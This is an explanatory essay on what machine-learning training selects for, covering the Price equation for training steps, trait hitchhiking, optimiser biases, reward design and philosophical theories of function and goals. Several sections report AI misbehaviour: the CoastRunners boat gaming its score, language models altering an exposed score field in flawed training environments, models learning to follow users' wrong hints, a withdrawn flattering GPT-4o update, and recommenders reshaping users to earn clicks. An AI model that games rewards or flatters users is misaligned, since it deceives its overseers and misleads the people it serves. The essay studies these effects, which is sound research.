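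Artiga disagreed about the levels. Anything red must be coloured, so nobody can test whether a device selected for redness or for colour by imagining a red ball with no colour. Warmth and enhancing fitness are not related in that way, because a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness. Artiga's own objection is that Sober's test separates causes from properties that cause nothing, but being a fly, being food and being a moving black dot all helped to cause the frog's success. The argument about frogs also changes the outcome, because it relies on imaginary frogs with a different visual system, while Sober's test is for finding what caused a fixed outcome.

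Artiga is right about colour, but Goode and Griffiths' main lesson still holds. Two causes of the same outcome need not be competing explanations of it. The search kept a right-runner because it ran right, because it touched the coin and because it scored well. All three explanations are true, and they describe successive steps in one process. "It was selected for scoring well" is also true of anything that training produces, so it doesn't distinguish one trained system from another. Nor does it imply that the system chooses its actions because of what it believes the grader rewards, since a system may score well without doing so.

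The dispute matters to biologists and philosophers partly because many of them define a trait's function, or "selected-effect function", as the effect it was selected for.

### The Price equation for a training step

Sober's toy is a filter, which lets some balls through and holds others back. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objected that selection often works without removing anything, and proposed a game in which balls copy themselves. Each blue ball makes two copies per generation, each red ball makes one, and no ball disappears. If the game starts with one ball of each colour, there are three blue balls and two red ones after one generation, and nine blue and four red after two. The share of blue balls rises from 50% to 60% and then to 69%. Reinforcement learning resembles this game more than the toy, since each step makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

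The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how the average level of a trait changes in such a process. Soubki and colleagues derived it for a training step. Let p and p′ be the probabilities of a particular prompt-response pair before and after the step, and let s and s′ be the amounts of some trait in that pair before and after, such as 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The reweighting factor ω = p′/p measures how much likelier the pair has become. Using this factor requires that the step gives no probability to a pair that had none before.

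The average of s′ under the new probabilities equals the average of ω·s′ under the old ones. If E denotes an average under the old probabilities, the change in the average trait is

ΔT = E[ω·s′] − E[s] = (E[ω·s] − E[s]) + E[ω·(s′ − s)].

The new probabilities add up to one, so E[ω] = 1. The expression in the first brackets is then the covariance of ω and s, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This gives the Price equation:

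ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·(s′ − s)].

The covariance is called the selection term. The remaining part, the transmission term, measures how the trait of a given pair changes. It is zero for any trait determined by the text alone, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, but it can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, because the same text may produce different internal activity after the parameters change.

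Luque's first generation provides a check. Let s be 1 for blue balls and 0 for red ones. The total grows by a factor of 2.5, so ω is 3/2.5 = 1.2 for blue and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for red. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the rise in the share of blue balls from 50% to 60%.

Suppose that every blue ball also has a stripe, which has no effect on copying. The covariance for stripes is also 0.1, because the same balls have both properties. Covariance therefore gives the correct change for both properties but cannot show which one was selected for. Finding that out requires an experiment that separates them, such as painting stripes on some red balls.

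### Traits that spread without appearing in the reward

Soubki and colleagues use "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They first studied it in a simulation simple enough to calculate exactly, using a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Actions with higher hidden quality were more likely to earn a reward. Each action also either had or lacked a trait, which never affected the reward. The researchers made the trait more common among good actions in some runs and among bad actions in others.

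Training made the trait more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality. This is selection of the trait without selection for it, as with the green balls. Quality caused both the reward and the trait, and relabelling which actions had the trait would not have changed the training.

The researchers also applied the equation to the experiment described earlier, in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered arithmetic questions with hints from users. Each question had four options, and the hints in training were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Only models whose training hints were right at least half the time later followed wrong hints. The total change estimated with the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where 0 means hints have no effect and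 1 means the model always copies them.

The test also shows that the selection term does not measure reward. All the hints in the test were wrong, so following one would have earned no reward. The covariance was still positive in the runs where the training hints were reliable, because what the model learned in training carried over to the new questions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Before training, ten of these features were correlated with whether the model's answers were correct, and five had no clear connection with correctness. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. For the ten correlated features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

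When they trained all the layers instead, transmission mattered for some features. One feature became weaker overall in the first three steps, even though the model had shifted towards responses that contained it. In one run, selection raised its average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that training disfavoured those responses.

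The close agreement shows that the researchers can estimate the terms well from samples, but it is not evidence about causes, because the equation holds for any trait, whether or not the trait affects the reward. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting rather than a forecast, since calculating ω requires the updated model. To find out whether a feature was selected for, they would have to switch it off and see whether the model gave fewer correct answers.

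### Was following hints a hitchhiker?

In the experiment with hints, unlike in the table, copying causes a guessing model to earn more reward. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying hints that are right half the time raises this to 50%, and copying the most reliable hints raises it to 90%. By Sober's definition there was therefore selection for following hints, although the definition of the reward doesn't include them.

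The results fit this explanation. The model did not learn to copy hints that were right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, or 10% of the time, which is worse. A model that can already do some of the arithmetic needs more reliable hints before copying them is worthwhile, so the exact threshold depends on the model's ability.

Following wrong hints, however, was a side effect of learning to follow hints in general, and was not itself rewarded in training. Soubki and colleagues are right that a reward for correct answers can spread a habit that leads to wrong ones. But their definition of hitchhiking depends on what the reward explicitly targets, so it includes both traits that cause reward and traits that merely accompany it. Biologists use "genetic hitchhiking" more narrowly, for a gene that spreads because it lies close to a useful one.

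The same ambiguity affects one of the paper's examples from biology. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and the paper presents these as a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it. But in the experiment it cites, males with artificially lengthened tails had more success in mating, which suggests there was selection for long tails. The paper's other example fits better. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

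This difference affects how to remove a trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an unwanted trait appears. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and hints are right 90% of the time, the penalty for agreeing with a hint would have to exceed about 0.87 for guessing to earn more reward than copying. Such a penalty would also take away most of the reward for correct answers that agree with the hint. It would be simpler to make the training hints less reliable, which would remove the reason for copying them. If a trait has no effect on reward, even a small penalty can shift the model towards equally good responses without it, where these exist.

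### Retraining as a test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for agency that uses more than correlations. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30%. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start going left.

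We can also distinguish what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values only as a means. If getting cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Most trained controllers would fail the basic test on their own, because their parameters no longer change after training. They would behave differently only if someone retrained them. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, rather than the finished policy. The right way to test what was selected for is to ask whether retraining would produce a different policy if the same actions led to different outcomes.

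For the game controllers, the designers could move the coin to the ledge in the training levels and run the search again. With argmax, the search would then return coin-seekers, which would show that contact with the coin affected what it selected. The designers would learn nothing from rewarding contact with the wall beside the coin, because no score would change. They would also have to repeat the search many times, because when several controllers tie, a different one may win by chance even if the game hasn't changed.

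The experiment with hints is already a test of this kind. By varying how often the hints were right, Soubki and colleagues changed how often copying led to reward, while the arithmetic questions stayed the same. The model learned to copy only when copying was rewarded, which is good evidence that training selected for copying. In the table simulation, they changed how closely the trait was tied to quality, but this didn't change which actions earned rewards. Retraining would have favoured the same actions whatever their labels, so training did not select for the trait, however common it became.

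## Which objective did the selecting, and whose goal it was

To run a retraining test, engineers have to know which score to change. The written reward is the obvious candidate, but it may not match what the designers wanted, and other parts of the training process also affect which system it produces.

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three specifications of an AI system, none of which is the selection score. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for, or the intended goal. The design specification is what they implement. It includes the specified objective, but *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "specification" broadly enough to cover the training environment and the learning algorithm too. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour, so it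 is a hypothesis about the pursued goal.

### The boat that circled for points

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), staff assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems. The agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

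This is specification gaming, because the agent did well on the specified objective in a way that defeated the intended goal. OpenAI had adopted the game's points as the reward, and training strengthened behaviour that earned points, so the specified objective and the selection score were the same and only the intended goal differed.

The game's developers devised the score for people, who mostly want to win the race anyway, and OpenAI reused it for an agent with no prior knowledge of races. The layout of the course also contributed, because the same points system would not have rewarded circling if the targets had not reappeared.

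DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a reward for steps toward a goal that is meant to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless it is potential-based. In the simplest version, every position on the course has a value, and each move earns the value of the new position minus the value of the old one. A boat that returns to its starting point then earns no shaping reward overall, because its gains and losses cancel.

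Language models can also find such loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate flaws, such as an exposed score field that the model could alter. The models often learned to exploit the flaws, and in some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. Anyone watching the boat could see it circling, but a developer who checked only the usual test results could have missed these shortcuts.

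### What the optimiser adds

Even a loss that matches the intended goal perfectly may leave many solutions tied, and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can favour some of them over others. Let E(θ) be the loss at parameters θ, ∇E its gradient and h the step size, so that each step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −h∇E. With infinitely small steps, the parameters would follow a smooth path downhill called the gradient flow. Real steps leave that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that they stay closer to the smooth path of a slightly different loss:

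Ẽ(θ) = E(θ) + (h/4)·‖∇E(θ)‖².

The extra term penalises steepness. Engineers often add penalties to a loss on purpose, which they call regularisation, but this one is implicit because it comes from the size of the steps.

To see where the term comes from, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E. Over a time h, the gradient flow of E moves the parameters by −h∇E + (h²/2)·H∇E, if we ignore terms in h³ and higher. The second part appears because the gradient changes along the way, and a single step of gradient descent lacks it. The penalty has the gradient (h/2)·H∇E, so adding it to E moves the parameters by a further −(h²/2)·H∇E over the same time. The two h² terms cancel, leaving −h∇E, the step gradient descent takes.

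For example, if E = θ²/2 and h = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.9. The flow of the original loss multiplies it by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048, and the flow of the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so both losses have the same global minima, but the penalty changes which of them the search reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b, and has one data point to fit. If the correct product is 1, then a = b = 1 fits perfectly, and so does a = 4 with b = 0.25. Near these solutions, the penalty is proportional to the loss times a² + b², and a² + b² is 2 for the first solution and about 16 for the second. In their experiments with this model, larger steps led to solutions with smaller parameters.

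They also found that larger steps led image classifiers to flatter regions of the loss, where accuracy on new images was higher. Step size could have affected accuracy in some other way, so as a control they added the penalty directly to the loss, which also raised accuracy.

The formula holds only for moderate step sizes. Barrett and Dherin thought that this range overlapped substantially with ordinary practice, but later work gives reason to doubt it. When the loss has curvature S in some direction, each step of size h multiplies the parameters' distance from the minimum by 1 − hS. If S exceeds 2/h, the parameters overshoot by more each time and should diverge. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that the curvature usually drops before this happens. In one example with a step size of 0.01, the curvature reached the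 threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters began to oscillate and the loss rose, but then the curvature dropped and the oscillations shrank. For the rest of training, the curvature hovered around the threshold, a condition known as the edge of stability.

The swings lower the curvature. The pushes from the two sides of the valley cancel to a first approximation, but a smaller effect, proportional to the square of the swing, remains and moves the parameters towards wider parts of the valley. Cohen and colleagues tested Barrett and Dherin's modified loss and found that it improved slightly on the ordinary gradient flow before the edge of stability but failed at the edge, where most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and the flow arises.

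They replaced it with a "central flow", an equation for the average path with the swings smoothed out, which accurately predicted long stretches of training in several kinds of network. Their derivation was informal and covered only training that uses all the examples at every step. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent under particular assumptions about the loss. The idea that finite steps favour flatter regions has therefore held up better than the formula.

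An implicit penalty also exists only relative to some idealised search. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a step of gradient descent is −h∇E by definition, so comparing the two gives a difference of zero. The penalty appears only when one compares the step with the smooth flow.

Other optimisers have different tendencies. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how parameters affect one another, remembered the earlier versions better than networks trained with AdamW, which largely treats each parameter separately. They also stored what they had learned in fewer dimensions, even when both networks started from identical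 parameters. Pascanu and colleagues offer these small experiments as illustrations, closer to thought experiments than to proof. The loss did not explicitly reward remembering the earlier tasks, but how well a network remembered them depended partly on the optimiser.

### An outer loop with a longer view

Developers often put one search inside another. In population-based training, several copies of a system learn in parallel, and at intervals the procedure replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. The inner search trains each copy to reduce the loss. The outer search compares the copies' results over a whole interval, so it can select for something the loss doesn't measure.

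Suppose a program recommends articles and learns only from the clicks it gets on the same day. Ordinary articles get 10 clicks a day and sensational ones get 9, so the inner search favours ordinary articles. But sensational articles also change readers' habits so that the next day's articles get 3 more clicks. Over ten days, a copy of the program that always recommends ordinary articles gets 100 clicks, and one that always recommends sensational articles gets 9 + 9 × 12 = 117. An outer search that compares ten-day totals keeps the second copy, although that copy's loss never credited a recommendation with the next day's clicks.

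In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied changes in a system's data that its own predictions or behaviour cause, such as a recommender changing who its users are. The designers want the system to do better by predicting well, but it could also do better by making its users easier to please. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do this "hidden" when the training method does not lead the system to act on it. They found that population-based training could lead learners with a short-sighted loss to act on it. An engineer who adds an outer loop like this just to tune a few settings may therefore change what the whole process selects for without editing the loss.

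In the example, the inner search keeps pushing every copy back towards ordinary articles. The sensational strategy can spread only if the copies differ in how much they use it and the outer search is strong or frequent enough to overcome that push. The existence of an outer loop is a reason to test for long-term effects, but it doesn't show that the system has learned to produce them.

### Selection by researchers

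People run an outer loop around training, deciding which runs to continue, which version to release and which methods to reuse. Reinforcement learning researchers usually want a method that earns high rewards, but they also care about how much computing power and data it needs and whether it works on many tasks without changes. None of these preferences has to appear in the reward for any particular task.

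Suppose the team with the 1,000 game controllers runs its argmax search ten times, breaking ties at random. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of producing a coin-seeker. The team then tests the ten results on a level with the coin on a ledge and releases one that leaves its path to get the coin, if there is one. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The team would have chosen a released coin-seeker over the right-runners because of this final check, not because of its coin score. If the team had instead chosen the controller with the simplest program, it might have favoured right-runners.

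Researchers also select rewards. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how an engineer works out the desired behaviour, writes a reward, trains an agent and checks what it does, usually several times. Because current algorithms may fail to find the best behaviour under a given reward, a correct reward can still produce a bad agent. The engineer then looks for whatever reward leads a particular algorithm to a satisfactory result. The final reward may therefore describe the engineer's aim poorly.

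Other projects can inherit such a choice through a benchmark. If a laboratory had kept the learning algorithms with the highest CoastRunners scores, it would have favoured those that were good at finding the lagoon.

### A different score at every stage

In pre-training, a language model's score depends on how well it predicts the next piece of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate chosen answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that use reinforcement learning with one or more rewards. A likely continuation of a web page may be a poor imitation of a chosen answer, and a good imitation may receive a low reward. The order of the stages also matters, because each starts from the model the previous one produced.

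For a deployed model, "the objective it was trained on" may not refer to any one thing, so it is clearer to name the stage. A single formula could still combine the scores. Training with a KL penalty, for instance, ideally combines a response's reward with its probability before that stage. But that combination depends on what the earlier stages happened to produce, no designer chose it as a goal, and it describes only the last stage.

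Even within one stage, the name of a reward may reveal little about what it favours. Developers often use a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to describe such a reward in plain language.

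The method first gives a language model examples of how responses to the same prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and asks it to propose objectives, such as "increase response length". Another model scores responses on each proposal. The method then fits a weighted sum of these scores to the reward and selects the proposal that most reduces the remaining error. It keeps the proposal only if several judging models score it consistently and its average score follows a regular trend during training. The next round concentrates on prompts where the weighted sum still predicts the reward badly.

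To test a finished list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the weighted sum and divided its average score on the original reward by that of a model trained directly on the original. The ratio consistently exceeded 90%, both for artificial rewards with three known ingredients and for reward models in public use. This is strong evidence that the lists contain much of what is needed to earn the reward. But the ratio does not account for the model's score before training. If training on the original reward raised a model's score from 0.8 to 1.0, and training on the weighted sum raised it only to 0.9, the ratio would be 90% even though the improvement was half as large.

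The tests with people gave weaker results. Participants saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best rival method and 20.6% for the untrained model. Choosing at random would have given 25%.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a model with a public reward model for helpfulness. In one of the lists of objectives that Obj-Disco then produced, specific and clear practical advice had a weight of 0.35, length had 0.27, and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" had 0.08. Obj-Disco found an objective that an automatic judge considered harmful in 58.8% of 34 trials. A method that asked for the whole list at once never found one. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives succeeded in 44.1% of trials,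 and the difference from Obj-Disco could easily be due to chance.

The lists varied from trial to trial, and one included reducing the endorsement of illegal activities, so a single list is best treated as a set of hypotheses. The weights have the same weakness as the covariances in the Price equation, because qualities that occur together can substitute for one another. Training on the list shows its objectives are enough to earn much of the reward, but other qualities might have earned as much. Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they replaced a harmful objective with its opposite and trained the model again. In ten further trials, the method found no harmful objective.

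Their comparisons also show that reward models with the same stated purpose can favour different things. They used three reward models, all meant to capture general preferences, to train the same language model on the same conversations. The first mainly favoured accurate information and varied vocabulary. The second favoured well-organised answers, refusals of harmful requests and sympathy for the user's feelings. The third, a smaller relative of the second, favoured cautious ambiguity and disclaimers over outright refusal. In another comparison, they kept one reward model and changed the prompts. Conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness led to objectives about accuracy and caution, while mathematical and logical prompts led to step-by-step reasoning. The effective selection score therefore depends on both the reward and the situations where training applies it.

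Obj-Disco needs saved checkpoints and a known score, so outsiders usually can't use it on commercial models. Chen and colleagues applied it to supervised fine-tuning by treating a low loss as a high reward, but they expect it to work less well on earlier stages of training, when a model may not yet follow instructions. Obj-Disco describes the reward and doesn't establish whether the model has adopted any of the listed objectives as its own goal.

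### Two mistakes about intention

One mistake is to infer the designers' aim from what the system does. An observer who saw only the boat might conclude that OpenAI wanted it to circle in the lagoon. The opposite mistake is to infer the system's aim from what the designers wanted, and to describe the boat as trying to finish the race but getting lost. Someone who believed this might train it for longer on the same score, which would probably make it better at circling.

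The first inference becomes reasonable when the designers saw the behaviour, could have changed it and chose to keep it. An engineer who revises a reward five times and then accepts the agent has shown that they consider its behaviour in the tested situations good enough. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, which is evidence that the company did not want the flattery. Knowingly leaving the update in place for a year would have suggested that it did, or at least that it did not mind.

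A written reward is also evidence of what its designer intended, if it is read with the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as an observation from which a system should infer the true objective. Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot only on roads and grass, and writes a reward with no penalty for driving into water. The missing penalty shows little about the designer's attitude to water, because a penalty would have made no difference in the tests. A robot that takes this into account will be cautious when it first encounters a lake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning this way can reduce harmful side effects.

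Their approach assumes that there is a true objective to infer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise represents the designer's preferences by one reward function and the written reward by another that approximates it. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) objects that people choose a reward based on their own picture of the task and of what the robot can do. If that picture is wrong, there may be no single reward that produces the behaviour they expect in both the world they imagine and the real one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that designers could write down their preferences with enough time, but that under time pressure they don't know which version is right. An observer may then be able to establish that the designers would reject some outcome, such as a robot in a lake, but not exactly what they wanted.

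Inferring the system's goal from the designers' goal is reasonable when training included situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes earned different scores, the search was strong enough for those differences to matter, and the trained system still acts as intended in new situations of that kind. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, it is fairly safe to say that the models trained on mostly wrong hints were not aiming to agree with the user, because agreeing had usually lost them the reward and they later ignored wrong hints. The fact that the designers wanted correct answers does not justify the same conclusion about the models trained on reliable hints.

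## Why "selected for" does not mean "ought to"

Two people can agree about what a training process selected for and still disagree about what the system is "supposed to" do. They may be using different standards: the effect that selection favoured, the aim of the system's makers or users, or what ought to happen all things considered.

Suppose a video site's recommender chooses what each viewer sees next, and training strengthened whatever kept people on the site longest. The company's aim is to sell subscriptions to its film channel, with no exception for emergencies. It used viewing time as the score because it expected people who watched more to subscribe more. One evening, a river is rising near a viewer's home, and the recommender can show one of three items:

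| Item | Expected time on the site | Chance of a subscription | Effect on the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next episode of a free serial | 50 minutes | 1% | Misses the flood warning |
| Trailer for the film channel | 10 minutes | 5% | Misses the flood warning |
| Local flood warning | 1 minute | 0% | Leaves home in time |

The recommender shows the episode, and this is the right choice judged by what training selected it for. By the company's standard it should have shown the trailer, and all things considered it should have shown the warning. If the company decided tomorrow that it cared only about viewing time, the episode would be the right choice by its standard too. If the evening were dry, there would be no warning to show. Neither change would affect what training had selected for.

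*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a machine learning system's "effect function", what it delivers, and its "purpose function", what people want to achieve with it. In one of its cases, the system delivers microbial signatures of cancer, and the purpose is a coherent picture of how cancer develops. Whether the purpose is justified is a separate question, which the paper illustrates with face recognition used to predict criminality. *Follow the Norm* (2026) points out that a system can cause harm by obeying a norm or do good by breaking one. A rigidly honest system may reveal private information, while a disloyal one may report fraud.

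### Functions as selected effects

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is, roughly, the effect that it was selected for. Larry Wright proposed an early version in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* summarises his version as saying that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition counts too many effects as functions. For example, if a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, but letting the current through isn't the grip's function.

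Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. Neander defines the function of an organism's part as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Later versions count only recent selection, so that flight is not a function of a penguin's flippers, which descend from limbs once used for flying.

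The theory explains how a trait's effect can help to explain why the trait exists. Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. A living zebra's stripes can't have caused themselves, but earlier zebras with stripes had more offspring because flies avoided them, which helps to explain why zebras have stripes now.

Neander's definition doesn't cover a neural network, which has no ancestors or genes. Garson argues that restricting functions to things that reproduce is arbitrary, and that a trait can also gain a function through differential retention, when it lasts longer than its rivals because of something it does. Garson and Papineau illustrate this in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* with a simplified rat brain. One connection between neurons makes the rat eat when it sees red things, and another when it sees blue things. Only the red things are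 food, so the brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. The surviving connection now has the function of causing the rat to feed, even though neither connection has copied itself.

Training a network looks much like this, since it keeps settings that lower the loss and changes those that don't. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the comparison explicitly and holds that the function of a configuration of weights (the parameters that training adjusts) depends on its role in reducing the loss.

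### Do rocks have functions?

Garson's extension seems to assign functions to too many things. Waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones, so those last because they are hard. Few people would say that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it wears away. Garson answered that selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's.

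Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, replied that this restriction is as arbitrary as the one Garson had removed. Biologists don't agree that members of a population must interact. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use don't affect each other, yet natural selection favours the strain that divides faster. Rocks small enough for each wave to lift and mix do interact, because they grind against many others, but this doesn't make anyone more inclined to attribute functions to them.

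Bourrat accepts that the rocks have a function but calls it uninteresting. For Bourrat, interesting functions come from processes that can build one improvement on another, as evolution did with the eye. This is a matter of degree, and Bourrat suggests the Price equation as a starting point for measuring it.

Garson has since amended the definition to require that members of a population be of the same type and help or hinder one another by using a common resource, as animals do at a water hole. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one does not meet this requirement, because the rocks are not using a common resource. Garson also defends the appeal to interaction by arguing that interactions exist regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas an investigator who defines a population by region has to choose the boundary.

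The amendment deals with the rocks but makes the case of neural networks less clear. In Guess and Check, each random network passes or fails the test regardless of the others, so the networks seem no more of a population than the rocks on the beach. Gradient descent works on only one network at a time. In reinforcement learning, possible responses to a prompt compete for probability, but calling probability a resource is a stretch. Bourrat's view fits training better. Gradient descent builds each change on earlier ones, so its products could have functions of the interesting kind even though nothing reproduces. The causal facts about what training selected are the same on either view, and the dispute is over whether to call the result a function.

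### Malfunction without commands

On the selected-effects theory, a thing's function comes from its history, so it can have a function that it is unable to perform. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, because pumping is still its function. Likewise, if a disk fault scrambled the recommender's weights so that it chose videos at random, it would still have its function but could no longer perform it.

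Failure doesn't always mean malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, notes that Millikan came to regard true malfunction as very rare, because most failures happen when conditions differ from those in which the trait performed its function. For example, the game controller that runs past a coin on a ledge isn't broken, but the level differs from every level in which running right led to the coin.

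Defenders of the theory call functions "normative" only in a weak sense. For Garson, the word means only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls these norms descriptive, and says that defenders may all agree that no claim about what ought to happen follows from a function without further premises. We can compare the recommender's present performance with its function, just as we can compare a river's present level with its usual one, but a shortfall doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to repair the recommender or fill the river.

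In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Sheldon Davies denied that history can support even this much. One of his arguments compares hearts with peppered moths. Soot from factories near Manchester darkened the tree trunks where the moths rested, so birds caught more of the pale moths and the dark ones took over. Selection favoured dark wings, not wings in general, so a pale moth doesn't belong to the dark-winged type and can't be a faulty member of it. Likewise, Davies argued, if selection defines the functional type by the ability to pump, a heart that can't pump falls outside the type and has no function to fail at.

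Sullivan-Bissett answers that the argument doesn't apply to a heart that once pumped and then stopped. Such a heart met the condition for membership, and Davies gives no reason why it must go on meeting it. Hearts that were defective from birth are harder to deal with, so Sullivan-Bissett proposes a broader type, whose members must have one of a range of suitable structures and descend from parts that selection favoured for the effect. People with Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often have a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Their hearts are similar enough in structure to normal ones to count as malfunctioning hearts, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue would not count. The required degree of similarity remains vague, though Sullivan-Bissett argues that facts about what selection targeted settle each case.

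The reply shows that the theory can allow for malfunction but, as Sullivan-Bissett acknowledges, leaves Davies's more general complaint unanswered. Davies (2014), in *Functions*, argues that norms of performance would have to rest on abstract "offices" or "roles" that cause nothing, and that people see malfunctions in nature only because they expect things of a certain kind to behave in a certain way. This is a strong objection to the view that past selection determines what something ought to do now. It has less force against Garson's modest version, which requires only two ordinary facts, a past effect and a present inability to produce it.

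### Butlin's argument about learning and goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some kinds of learning produce only functions, while others also give the whole system a goal. Both are standards of success, and something can have a function without a goal, as the heart does. A function applies to a feature of a system, such as a pattern of weights, and is the effect that caused learning to keep that feature. A goal applies to everything the system does over a period of interaction with its surroundings.

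Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. On this theory, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets is an agent because learning made one of its internal states cause pecking, partly because that state correlated with red pellets. But AlexNet, an image classifier, meets the same conditions. It learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched the pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet pursues anything, and looks for what the theory is missing.

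AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each input and the system's answer has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation the system faces afterwards, and the system has to learn to make use of this. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

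R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the recommender plans two evenings for a viewer. On the first evening, it can show sports highlights, which hold the viewer for 30 minutes, or the slow opening of a drama, which holds them for 20. After the highlights, it can hold the viewer for at most another 30 minutes on the second evening. After the opening, the viewer returns for a 60-minute finale. With γ = 0.9, the estimates settle at 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 for the highlights and 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74 for the drama. The recommender learns to show the drama because it leads to more viewing on the second evening.

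Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that a system is an agent with a goal if and only if learning of this kind produced its outputs. If training credited each recommendation only with the minutes that immediately followed, the recommender would learn to show the highlights. It would have functions but no goal, even though its choices would affect the second evening just as much.

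Engineers could record every choice the Q-learning recommender makes and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. Because the criterion concerns history, only the recommender would have a goal, even if the two always behaved alike. Butlin accepts this surprising result, and also holds that a reinforcement learning system keeps its goal after training ends and its weights stop changing.

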